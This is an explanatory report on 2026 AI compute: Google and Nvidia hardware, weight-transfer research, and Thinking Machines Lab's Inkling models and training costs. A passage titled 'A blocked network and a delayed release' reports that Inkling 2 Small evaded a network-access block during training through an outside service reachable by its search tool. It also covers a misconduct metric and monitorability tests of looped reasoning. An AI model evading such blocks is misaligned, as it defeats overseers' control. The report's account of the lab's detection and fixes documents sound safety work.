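Jiang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, also have the inference machines pass pieces of the model to each other, so the training machines send only one copy in total. They tested models with 16 billion to a trillion weights on 16 to 512 H100 GPUs. Compared with an open-source system called Miles, their software cut the average time that GPUs stood idle by a factor of up to 42, with the largest reduction on the smallest model. For the trillion-weight model, the factor was 5.4 against Miles' faster method and 16.6 against its default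 one. The published sizes and network speeds imply that the transfer took a little under three seconds, while the default method left GPUs idle for roughly 40.

They also found that the asynchronous option, which transfers weights in the background, can make GPUs lose more time than stopping everything for the transfer. With a 30-billion-weight model, GPUs lost 0.61 seconds per update when the transfer ran in the background and 0.14 seconds when everything stopped. The background version first copies the weights into CPU memory, and on a fast network that copying took longer than waiting for the direct transfer. It could still save time over slower connections, such as those between two data centers.

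Ye and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built a system that keeps a central list of which GPUs hold which version of the weights. An inference machine that needs the new version can copy it from any GPU that has it, even one that has received only part of it so far. They tested the system on 1,024 GPUs with a mock model of a trillion weights, made by repeating the layers of a smaller one. The standard Nvidia software stopped all 1,024 GPUs for 5.3 seconds, while their system stopped only the 256 inference GPUs, for 3.1 seconds on average. This cut the total GPU time lost by a factor of almost seven. But the original delay was less than 2% of a five-minute cycle, so the saving would matter mainly in jobs that update the weights more often.

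These results make Google Cloud's claim of "near-instantaneous" transfer plausible, if it means a second or two for a model of Inkling's size. Licker and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds with 400-gigabit connections, half the speed of those on the A4X Max. The network caused little of the delay they measured. On one training GPU, reassembling the weights from their separate pieces took 0.52 seconds and waiting for other GPUs took 0.36, while sending data added at most 0.04 seconds that did not overlap with other work. Google's Jupiter network can therefore account for only part of the speed. If the lab sent all of Inkling's weights through a single GPU, each update would take about 20 seconds even on that network.

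## What Google and Nvidia announced at Cloud Next 2026

On 22 April 2026, the day of its agreement with Thinking Machines Lab, Google Cloud announced the hardware that would follow the lab's GB300 machines. It introduced the A5X, which runs on Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, along with two new TPUs and Virgo, a network that takes over some of Jupiter's functions. The A5X was especially relevant to the lab, which had agreed in March to deploy a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems but had not said who would host them.

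### The A5X

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, according to NVIDIA, the same numbers as a GB300 rack. The chips, the ConnectX-9 network cards and the sixth version of NVLink are new. Google Cloud rents out the A5X as bare metal, like the A4X Max.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) wrote in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that the A5X would also use ideas from Falcon, an open-source set of rules for how fast a network card sends data and what it does when data fails to arrive. Google and Nvidia are developing Falcon together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

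A customer can connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site, which would take about 1,100 racks and 0.3 gigawatts of power, based on Foxconn's estimate of 3,557 racks per gigawatt. A customer can also connect up to 960,000 GPUs across several sites, which would take about 13,300 racks and 3.7 gigawatts. The gigawatt that Thinking Machines Lab plans to deploy would be enough for more than three of the largest single-site clusters.

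Both numbers are limits of the network, and Google hasn't said it will buy that many GPUs. The April announcements gave 960,000 GPUs only as the maximum size of a cluster, although ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) described it as a planned expansion. At Foxconn's upper estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt, a cluster that size would cost about $176 billion to build.

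### Nvidia's tenfold claims

NVIDIA advertises up to 10 times lower inference cost per token and up to 10 times more tokens per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for "the prior generation". That presumably means Blackwell, but NVIDIA did not specify whether it meant the GB200 or the newer GB300. It also did not name the AI model or say how quickly each user got an answer. Speed matters because a server can produce more tokens from the same power if it handles more conversations together and responds to each user more slowly.

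The two claims are closely related:

$$\text{cost per token} = \frac{\text{cost of running one megawatt for an hour}}{\text{tokens produced by one megawatt in an hour}}$$

Vera Rubin racks probably cost more per megawatt than earlier Nvidia racks, so even if they produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt, the cost per token would probably fall less than tenfold. Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for an earlier generation, while Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for Vera Rubin. If the cost rose from $35 billion to $47 billion, the cost per token would fall by a factor of about 7.4. This calculation is rough because it leaves out electricity and the two firms may have counted different things.

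A customer's savings also depend on what Google charges. When GPUs are scarce, a cloud provider can keep much of the gain by raising its hourly price.

The claims don't cover training, for which Thinking Machines Lab also wants Vera Rubin. The lab's experience with the GB300 suggests some caution, because Nvidia's best benchmark results for that chip were four to five times better than for Hopper, while the lab reported a doubling, probably also over Hopper.

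### How Virgo differs from Jupiter

In the lab's A4X Max clusters, Jupiter connects the racks. On the A5X and the new training TPU, Google divides the traffic between three networks, which Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, describe:

- A very fast local network connects the chips within a group. On Nvidia machines this is NVLink, within a rack. TPUs use Google's own inter-chip links.
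- Virgo carries data between AI chips in different groups at the same site, such as the gradients that they average after each training step.
- Jupiter connects the AI chips to storage and ordinary computers, and connects one site to another.

Google separated the networks partly because training produces bursts of traffic, often shorter than a millisecond, and a general-purpose network can run out of space for the waiting data. The separation also lets Google redesign Virgo for each new generation of chips without affecting the connections to storage.

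Virgo has only two layers of switches, so data passes through fewer of them on its way. This requires switches with a very large number of ports. In a two-layer network where every chip can send at full speed, each lower switch uses half of its ports for chips and half for the upper switches. If a switch has *p* ports, the network can connect at most

$$\frac{p^2}{2} \text{ chips}$$

Switches with 64 ports could connect only 2,048 chips this way. Google connects up to 134,000 training TPUs, which would require switches with at least 518 ports if each TPU has its own port. Virgo also consists of several parallel networks, called planes, each with its own controls. If one plane fails, the others can keep carrying data.

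According to Siman-Tov and Singh, Virgo gives each training TPU up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation and cuts the delay on an idle network by 40%. Its total capacity between two halves of a 134,000-chip cluster is 47 petabits (million gigabits) a second. That is about 350 gigabits a second per chip if Google counts traffic in both directions, or 700 if it counts only one. Both figures are below the 800 for each GPU on the A4X Max. Google's announcements don't give the corresponding figures for the A5X.

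### What training across several sites requires

Google advertises clusters of more than a million TPUs across several sites, as well as the 960,000 GPUs. Siman-Tov and Singh explain that the largest training jobs need more power and space than one data center can provide. But the sites don't work together as closely as racks in one building, because distance adds a delay that faster equipment can't remove.

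Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber. Training a mixture-of-experts model with 60 layers requires four data exchanges per layer, or 240 per step. If every exchange had to cross 1,000 kilometers, the travel time alone would add 1.2 seconds per step. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, a GPU needed 1.6 seconds for all the calculations in a step.

Engineers can avoid most of this by keeping a full copy of the model at each site. Each site trains on different text, and the sites only have to combine their gradients at the end of each step, though that still takes a lot of bandwidth. For a model the size of the lab's Inkling, one set of gradients takes up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes per value. Sending it would take 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits a second, or 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits a second. Adding sites also means processing more text between updates,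 and very large batches can make training less efficient.

The software has to cope with frequent faults. The study of 32,000 GPUs found 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs per server, a job on 960,000 GPUs would be interrupted 276 times a day at that rate, or about once every five minutes. If the whole job restarted each time, it would make almost no progress. The sites therefore need to continue without the broken machines and let them rejoin later.

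Google does this for TPUs with Pathways, the system that Google DeepMind uses to train Gemini. One program directs all the chips, and the job can shrink, pause or switch to replacement chips if a group of chips fails. Google made a version available to all its cloud customers in November, according to *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026). In their April announcements, Google and Nvidia did not name the software that would coordinate 960,000 GPUs.

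Google also promised "near-linear" scaling to a million TPUs, meaning twice as many chips would do almost twice as much work. It published no training run of that size to support the claim.

### Why Google made two TPUs

Google's eighth-generation TPU comes as two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference and reinforcement learning. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) argues that the two jobs now need different hardware. Each chip can do both jobs but is better at the one it was designed for.

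Training speed depends mainly on how fast a chip calculates, while the speed of generating answers depends more on how fast it reads its memory. The 8i calculates more slowly than the 8t but reads its memory about 30% faster. The 8i can do about 1,170 operations on 4-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with about 1,930 for the 8t.

The 8i also has 384 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, three times as much as the 8t. Google wants to use it to store the records of ongoing conversations, so the chip spends less time waiting for its main memory. This is far less than the chip's 288 gigabytes of main memory, but 1,024 chips together have 393 gigabytes of on-chip memory.

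Google also connected the chips in different ways. The 8t uses a three-dimensional grid, called a torus, in which each chip has direct links only to its neighbors and the edges wrap around. To reach a distant chip, data has to pass through the chips in between. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route takes

$$\frac{8}{2} + \frac{8}{2} + \frac{16}{2} = 16 \text{ steps}$$

This works well for ordinary training, where most data goes to neighboring chips. It is slower for mixture-of-experts models, where a token may need an expert on any chip. Google therefore developed a layout called Boardfly for the 8i. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and every group has direct optical links to every other. Data can travel between any two of 1,024 chips in at most seven steps. Gupta and Mugazambi report that Boardfly reduces delay by up to 50% in jobs with a lot of communication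 between chips.

The 8i also has a circuit that speeds up combining results from different parts of the chip. It replaces the four SparseCores in Ironwood, the previous TPU. The 8t still has SparseCores, which help look up scattered entries in large tables, as recommendation systems often do.

For reinforcement learning, a lab could use the 8i to generate attempts and the 8t to update the weights. In November, Google released TPU Sync, an open-source program that speeds up the transfer of new weights.

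Having two designs may also help Google negotiate with suppliers. Broadcom had been its only TPU development partner since 2015, but MediaTek joined for this generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, from heise online, reports that Broadcom helped design the 8t and MediaTek is leading work on the 8i.

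### Comparing the TPUs with GB300 and Rubin

The table compares single chips, except in the last row. The Rubin memory and speed figures are from Nvidia's introduction of the chip in January 2026.

| | GB300 | Rubin | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| 4-bit operations per second | 15 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion (training), 50 quadrillion (inference) | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
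| Link to other chips in the group | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Chips in a group | 72 | 72 | 9,600 | 1,024 |

Per chip, the TPUs are close to the GB300 but well behind Rubin. Rubin reads its memory more than three times as fast as the 8t and does almost three times as many 4-bit operations in training. Tom's Hardware also concluded that the new TPUs do not close the gap with Nvidia in raw specifications. Two weaker chips can still be a better purchase than one stronger chip if together they cost less, but neither company had published prices for the new machines in April.

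Nvidia's higher speed for Rubin inference relies on a feature that compresses data as the chip works, so its training speed is the fairer comparison with Google's figure. Google gives the speed of the 8i's links as 19.2 terabits a second, while Nvidia uses terabytes, so Google's number is eight times larger than it would be in Nvidia's unit. The table's link speed for the 8t is inferred from Google's report that both chips doubled Ironwood's link speed, which means the 8t should match the 8i.

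Groups of chips are even harder to compare. A full group of 8t chips, which Google calls a superpod, can do 121 quintillion operations a second, the same as 112 GB300 racks combined. But any two GPUs in an Nvidia rack can communicate through a switch, while data in a superpod may have to pass through many other TPUs. A superpod is better suited to a large training job that mostly sends data between neighboring chips. For a model with many experts, a rack's 72 closely connected GPUs may be more useful than the same number of TPUs in a superpod's torus network.

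Google's comparison with its older chip is also generous. Vahdat and Lohmeyer claim that the 8t has nearly three times the computing performance of previous generations. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists an Ironwood pod at 42.5 quintillion operations a second, and the superpod's figure is 2.85 times as high. However, the superpod's figure is for 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood could not process directly. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 4-bit mode doubled the speed of the chip's matrix unit. In 8 bits, a superpod would presumably reach about 60 quintillion, only 1.4 times Ironwood's figure. A lab that trains in 8 bits would therefore see much less of the improvement, as it would on Blackwell Ultra.

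Google also claims up to 2.7 times more training per dollar for the 8t than for Ironwood, and up to 1.8 times more inference per dollar for the 8i. Nvidia's tenfold claims compare Vera Rubin with Nvidia's previous generation, so neither set of ratios shows whether a TPU or a Rubin GPU would be cheaper for a particular job. To find out, a lab would have to run the same model on both, with the same number format and the same waiting time for users.

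In November, Google announced two more versions. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, with 384 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 17.2 terabytes a second, much closer to Rubin's memory speed. The TPU 8tx combines the 8t chip with AMD processors and the Boardfly layout, for customers who need to keep their data encrypted.

### Gemini on Nvidia chips, encryption and managed training

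Google and Nvidia also announced a preview of Gemini, Google's leading model, on Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which compete with Google's own chips. The preview is available through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services in a customer's own data center, so a bank or government agency can use Gemini without sending sensitive records to Google's sites.

The service uses confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even during processing, so the machines' operators can't read it. Ordinary encryption protects data only in storage and in transit. Google and Nvidia also announced a preview of confidential computing on G4 machines, which use smaller Blackwell GPUs. Vera Rubin extends confidential computing across a whole rack, so the protection can cover models too large for one GPU.

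The third product was a managed service for reinforcement learning. Google sizes the cluster, runs the job and restarts it after faults, while the customer decides what the model should learn. The service uses NVIDIA's NeMo RL software. NVIDIA presented the service as a way to train open models, while Vahdat and Lohmeyer emphasized adapting Gemini to a company's needs.

This makes Google a competitor of Tinker, which also manages GPUs for its customers. Tinker customers write the training loop themselves and can download the resulting weights, so Tinker may appeal more to researchers who want to try unusual methods. But Google can sell its service to companies that already keep their data on Google Cloud, and it doesn't have to rent the machines from a rival.

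### What had reached customers by December 2026

According to Nvidia, OpenAI was already using Google's A4X Max machines and the older A4X, which uses GB200 racks, in April to run large-scale inference for ChatGPT and other services. Google was renting these machines to OpenAI even though OpenAI competes directly with Google's Gemini. Nvidia did not disclose how many GPUs OpenAI used or what share of ChatGPT's traffic they handled.

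Google had promised the A5X for later in 2026. By July, Vera Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). A cloud provider may test such racks or reserve them for a few customers before it offers them widely. The AI company Ineffable Intelligence had chosen Google's Vera Rubin machines in June, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026).

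In October, Google and Nvidia said the A5X would be generally available in November. ServerNews reported that the launch would be in Europe, but Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026) that Europe would follow later. It is unclear whether Google met the November date. Amazon's Vera Rubin machines became generally available on 1 December, according to Buck's *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (2026).

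The April announcement said the new TPUs would be available soon, but in mid-November Google Cloud still listed the 8t, the 8i and both later versions as "Coming soon". Ironwood was the newest TPU customers could order. Google's TPU business was nevertheless growing. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that it had nearly 100 customers by November, some of whom could install the chips in their own data centers.

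ServerNews reported that confidential computing on the G4 machines became generally available in October. Google also planned to offer it on the A4X Max, which Thinking Machines Lab rents.

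## The models the lab trained on GB300 systems, May to November 2026

Thinking Machines Lab released its first models in 2026, while waiting for the Vera Rubin systems. It trained at least three of them on GB300 NVL72 racks: Inkling, Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small.

### The interaction preview and Inkling

In May 2026 the lab previewed a system it calls interaction models, which lets a user work with an AI by voice and video in real time. The system also needs a model for slower reasoning in the background, and Thinking Machines designed Inkling partly for that role. Inkling therefore accepts sound and images as well as text. A thin layer converts the sound and images into the same form as text tokens, and the rest of the model processes everything together.

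The lab released Inkling on 15 July with open weights. The model has 975 billion weights but uses 41 billion for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks six of 256 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token.

The lab first pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned the model on examples written by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fine-tuning took a small share of the computation after pretraining, and most went into asynchronous reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts over two long runs. The model's average score on a set of reasoning tests rose by about the same amount each time the training doubled.

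During this stage, the lab also taught Inkling to adjust how long it thinks. An instruction specified the level of effort, and the grader subtracted a penalty for every token, which was larger at low effort. The model's written reasoning gradually became terser and dropped much of its grammar, although no grader had rewarded that style. To discourage guessing on factual questions, the lab set the rewards so that answering raised the model's expected reward only if it was likely to be right.

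### A smaller model that nearly matched Inkling

Inkling-Small followed on 30 July. It has 276 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them per token. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the lab started training it after Inkling, using improved data and training settings. The lab also used Inkling as a teacher. The small model wrote answers, and training moved its token probabilities closer to Inkling's. The lab previewed the model on 15 July, then spent two more weeks on reinforcement learning for coding.

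The table compares the two models with two open Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, and with Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Humanity's Last Exam tests models on expert-level questions, SWE-bench Verified tests them on fixing real software bugs, and τ³-Banking tests them on handling customer requests at a bank. GDPval-AA rates office work on a scale like the one used to rate chess players.

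| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 31.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6% | over 80% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 | 1269 | 1190 | 1514 | 1760 |

The lab acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. It recommended the model as a base for customers to fine-tune on Tinker. Some of the SWE-bench scores come from the developers of the other models, who may have used different software to run the test.

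Inkling-Small is weaker than Inkling at recalling facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, its preview version answered 20.9% correctly, compared with 43.9% for Inkling. A model with fewer weights has less room to store facts, and better training doesn't fully make up for that. The Decoder also reports that Inkling-Small fell behind on agent-based tasks, which fits its τ³-Banking score, but that it used only about 24,000 output tokens per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open model, used 45,000.

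### How the lab trained Inkling 2 Small

The lab announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. It has 594 billion weights, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, and uses 17 billion per token. The Chinese technology news report *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (智东西, 2026) relays the lab's account of the training. The first stage of pretraining covered 8.4 trillion tokens in 68 hours on GB300 NVL72 racks. The lab then added 3.8 trillion tokens of better and more recent data, followed by records of models reasoning and using tools. Some of these came from Kimi K3 and the lab's earlier models.

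The lab used Nvidia's 4-bit format from the start of pretraining. In theory, a GB300 calculates three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, but Thinking Machines' *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* reports that pretraining became only 8% faster than with 8-bit numbers throughout. The lab used 4 bits only in the expert layers, and only while running text through the model. It kept 8 bits for tracing the model's error back, because rounding errors that lean in one direction can build up there. Running text through the model is about a third of the arithmetic, so making all of it three times as fast would speed up a training step by only 29%. The faster arithmetic also exposed a bottleneck in communication between GPUs, which the lab then had to reduce.

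Reinforcement learning gained more, at 20%, partly because GPUs can read the smaller 4-bit weights from memory faster when they generate text.

For Inkling, the lab had trained separate models for reasoning and agent tasks, then merged their abilities into one model. For Inkling 2 Small, it combined all the training in a single run on 2,048 GPUs that lasted nine days and produced more than 17 million attempts. Hidden tests scored most of the code, and another AI model judged documents and tool use. For web applications, the grader compared screenshots.

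The run updated the weights 1,075 times, or about once every 12 minutes. Half of the attempts finished within 8 minutes, but one in a hundred took four hours or more. Each update used about 16,000 attempts, so a typical batch would have included about 160 of these long ones. If the lab had waited for them before every update, the run would have taken at least 179 days. The lab almost certainly trained asynchronously, as it had with Inkling, and the longest attempts spanned 20 or more versions of the model. Fu and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they allowed training on attempts up to 16 updates old, but only a small share of the lab's attempts can have been that old.

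Fast weight transfers, which Google Cloud emphasized in April, would have made little difference to this run. Inkling 2 Small takes up 1.19 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending all of it through a single GPU's 800-gigabit connection would take 12 seconds, less than 2% of the time between updates.

### A blocked network and a delayed release

During one training run, a monitoring program found that Inkling 2 Small had got around a block on network access by reaching the internet through an outside service that its search tool could contact. The lab paused the training, closed the gap and removed the tasks that needed a network connection. It also added a check before each tool use; the earlier monitor had reviewed actions only afterwards. Then it resumed the run.

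The lab also penalized rule-breaking during training and rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks. The lab's internal measure of misconduct covers behavior such as inventing results or ignoring instructions, and lower scores are better. Inkling 2 Small scored 14.9 and Inkling-Small 75.2, according to 智东西. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.8.

Unlike the first two models, Inkling 2 Small launched with closed weights. Thinking Machines had argued in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* for releasing models in stages because nobody can take back weights once they are public. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the lab promised to release the weights the following week, after outside experts had finished testing the model's safety. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker but not download the result.

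It is unclear whether the lab released the weights for Inkling 2 Small as planned. Its announcement of that model links only to Tinker and the model card, while its announcements of Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Mini link to the weights on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the lab may not have updated the page.

The lab released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November. The model has 26.4 billion weights and needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. It passes each token through its middle layers three times, which allows more calculation without more weights. The extra passes could make the model harder to monitor, because more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text it produces.

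Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes tests of this risk on a research version with an adjustable number of passes. Without written reasoning, the model could handle 16-second tasks with one pass and 37-second tasks with three. Its written reasoning got shorter as the lab added passes but stayed readable, and the model did not become more likely to sabotage its tasks.

### Why a score of 31 can be better than 41

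Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Intelligence Index. It gave Inkling 41 in July and Inkling 2 Small 31 in November. The two scores are not directly comparable because the November score comes from a newer version of the index, which uses harder tests.

On the November version, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher than Inkling-Small, which scored 13. Since Inkling-Small roughly matched Inkling in July, Inkling would probably score in the teens.

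| Model | Announced | Total weights | Weights used per token | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 20 |

Less than four months after Inkling-Small, Inkling 2 Mini beat it by seven points with a tenth of the weights. Inkling 2 Mini's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

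Inkling 2 Small also scored higher than Inkling on tests that stayed the same. On MMMU Pro, a test of image understanding, Inkling scored 73.5% and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.6%. In a comparison of interactive 3D scenes, Artificial Analysis rated Inkling at 583 and Inkling 2 Small at 1021.

Some of the improvement comes from longer answers. Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and costs $1.18 per task instead of $0.20. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same score, costs $7.77. Inkling 2 Small also gives fewer false answers to factual questions, but mostly because it attempts fewer of them, 53% instead of 77%. The share it gets right rose only from 32% to 34%.

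Releasing its weights would have made Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring open model from outside China in the early November rankings. The best open model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. On FrontierCode, a coding test, Inkling 2 Small solved 25.4% of the tasks, compared with 17.3% for Kimi K3 and 28.5% for a recent DeepSeek model.

The lab also tested how well the model learns from fine-tuning and how well it can fine-tune other models, both of which matter to Tinker's customers. On an investment analysis task, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level Inkling-Small reached after 200. In another test, Inkling 2 Small had 12 hours and $500 of Tinker credit to train a small Qwen model to forecast figures such as the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. It tried reinforcement learning, which made the forecasts overconfident, and went back to training on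 worked examples. After 4 hours 17 minutes and $426, the Qwen model's errors on new data were about 15% lower.

### What Inkling's pretraining cost

The lab has not published the cost of training Inkling, but the size of the model and of its training data allow an estimate. For each token, training takes about six operations per active weight, two to run the text through the model and four to work backwards through the layers. For Inkling, this gives

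$$6 \times 41 \text{ billion} \times 45 \text{ trillion} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

Thinking Machines says a GB300 can do 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data. If the GPUs training Inkling ran at 35% of that speed, pretraining would have taken about 3.5 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $4 an hour.

The 35% is a guess, and the lab may have used 8-bit numbers for some of the work. Nvidia's June benchmark provides a check. Each GB300 processed 6,338 tokens a second while training DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion weights per token. Adjusting for Inkling's 41 billion gives about 5,700 tokens a second. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

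| Assumed speed | GPU-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of the 8-bit maximum | 1.8 million | $7 million |
| Nvidia's benchmark speed, adjusted for size | 2.2 million | $9 million |
| 35% of the 16-bit maximum | 3.5 million | $14 million |
| 20% of the 16-bit maximum | 6.1 million | $25 million |

The formula leaves out some of the work in the attention layers, which compare each token with earlier ones. The omitted work should be small for Inkling, because five out of six of its attention layers compare each token only with nearby ones. The hourly price is also uncertain. Even at $11.46 an hour, the high price that Google paid SpaceX, the slowest case in the table would cost about $70 million.

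The same formula gives 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for pretraining Inkling 2 Small on 12.2 trillion tokens, about a ninth of Inkling's total. At 35% of the maximum 16-bit speed, that would take 395,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.6 million. Finishing the first 8.4 trillion tokens in 68 hours would have required about 4,000 GPUs at that speed, though the lab has not published how many it used.

### What else a contract worth billions pays for

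Inkling 2 Small's nine days of reinforcement learning took 442,000 GPU-hours. At $4 an hour, that cost about $1.8 million, slightly more than the estimate for its pretraining. Inkling's 30 million attempts would have cost about $3 million if each took as much GPU time as one of Inkling 2 Small's. The true figure could be higher because Inkling uses more weights per token, or lower because its answers were probably shorter. Inkling-Small's pretraining would add $4 million if it used as many tokens as Inkling's.

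Together, these runs come to about $25 million, or just over 1% of the April agreement's lowest reported value of $2 billion. Over three years, $2 billion would pay for about 15,200 GPUs at $5.00 per GPU-hour, enough to repeat Inkling's pretraining in about ten days. The lab must therefore want the machines mainly for other work.

Experiments use some of the computing capacity. Before a large run, a lab trains many smaller models to compare data and settings, and most of them are never released. The comparison on the investment task also required several training runs per model, because the lab searched for the best learning rate and averaged the Inkling models' results over three runs. If it tried five learning rates with three runs each, it would have needed 15 runs for one Inkling model.

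Reinforcement learning also used AI models as graders, which need GPUs that the estimates above may not include. For Inkling, one grader searched the web to check each factual claim in an answer, and for Inkling 2 Small, a grader often examined how the model had approached a coding problem.

Serving customers can cost more than training. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* lists eight B300 GPUs as enough to run one copy of Inkling at full precision. At $4 per GPU per hour, one copy would cost about $280,000 a year and a thousand copies about $280 million. A 4-bit version needs half as many GPUs. Thinking Machines also has to keep GPUs ready for every other model that Tinker offers.

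The lab's largest use of the computing is probably training its next generation of models. Axios reported in July that the lab was already training more powerful successors to Inkling. Pretraining costs grow with the number of active weights and tokens, so a model with five times Inkling's active weights and three times its data would cost 15 times as much to pretrain, about $210 million. A few such runs, with the related experiments and reinforcement learning, could use up much of a contract in the low billions of dollars.

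### Did the lab train the models on Google's machines?

The lab says it trained Inkling, Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small on GB300 NVL72 racks, and NVIDIA confirmed the hardware for Inkling. Neither company appears to have said who owned the racks. The model card covers the GPUs needed to run Inkling but not those used to train it. Willison (2026) noted that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

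Google Cloud is the most likely supplier of the GB300 systems. It had worked with the lab since 2025, called the lab one of its first GB300 customers, and listed training frontier models among the purposes of the April agreement. But many clouds rent out GB300 racks, which are a standard Nvidia product. The agreement was reportedly non-exclusive, and the lab also has a contract with Crusoe, another supplier of AI computing. The racks can't have come from the lab's March deal with Nvidia, which covers Vera Rubin systems from 2027.

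The April agreement may not have covered Inkling's pretraining, even if Google supplied the racks. John Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, reportedly said pretraining began the previous winter. Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* is consistent with this, as it dates the start of data collection for the lab's models to 2025. At 3.5 million GPU-hours, the run would take 37 days on 4,000 GPUs or 71 days on 2,048, so if it began in January it could have ended before 22 April. In that case, any machines Google supplied would have come under the 2025 agreement or as part of the early tests that Google Cloud mentioned in April.

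The later work fits the April agreement better. The extra coding practice for Inkling-Small took place in the second half of July. Kimi K3 probably came out between July and November, since the lab compared Inkling with Kimi K2.6 in July but Inkling 2 Small with Kimi K3 in November. The lab can only have trained on Kimi K3's output after that release, and by then it had expanded its capacity at Google Cloud. The 2,048 GPUs for Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning would have filled only 512 A4X Max machines, or about 28 racks. The timing and size make it plausible that the lab used Google's machines for this work, but they don't rule out another supplier.

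## How Google sold Nvidia chips and TPUs to AI labs, June to December 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to rent machines with Nvidia chips to Thinking Machines Lab. Over the rest of the year, it supplied both Nvidia chips and TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, to other AI labs. It also agreed to put TPUs in a rival cloud provider's data centers.

AIwire's *Role Reversal* (2024) reports that Google once compared its TPUs head-to-head with Nvidia's GPUs, but had softened its tone by late 2024, when it was preparing its data centers for Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

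### Why Google rents out a rival's chips

Many customers already have software written for Nvidia's CUDA. eWeek's *Google Cloud Splits AI TPUs to Challenge Nvidia* describes Google as offering TPUs to customers willing to build around Google's software, and Nvidia systems to those who want to keep their existing tools. SiliconANGLE argued in April 2026 that no single custom chip can match Nvidia's reach, because Nvidia also sells the processors, networks and software that go with its GPUs.

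Whether it pays to rewrite code for a TPU depends on how much computing a lab buys. If switching costs a fixed amount and then cuts the bill by a certain share, the lab breaks even when

$$\text{computing bill} = \frac{\text{cost of switching}}{\text{share saved}}$$

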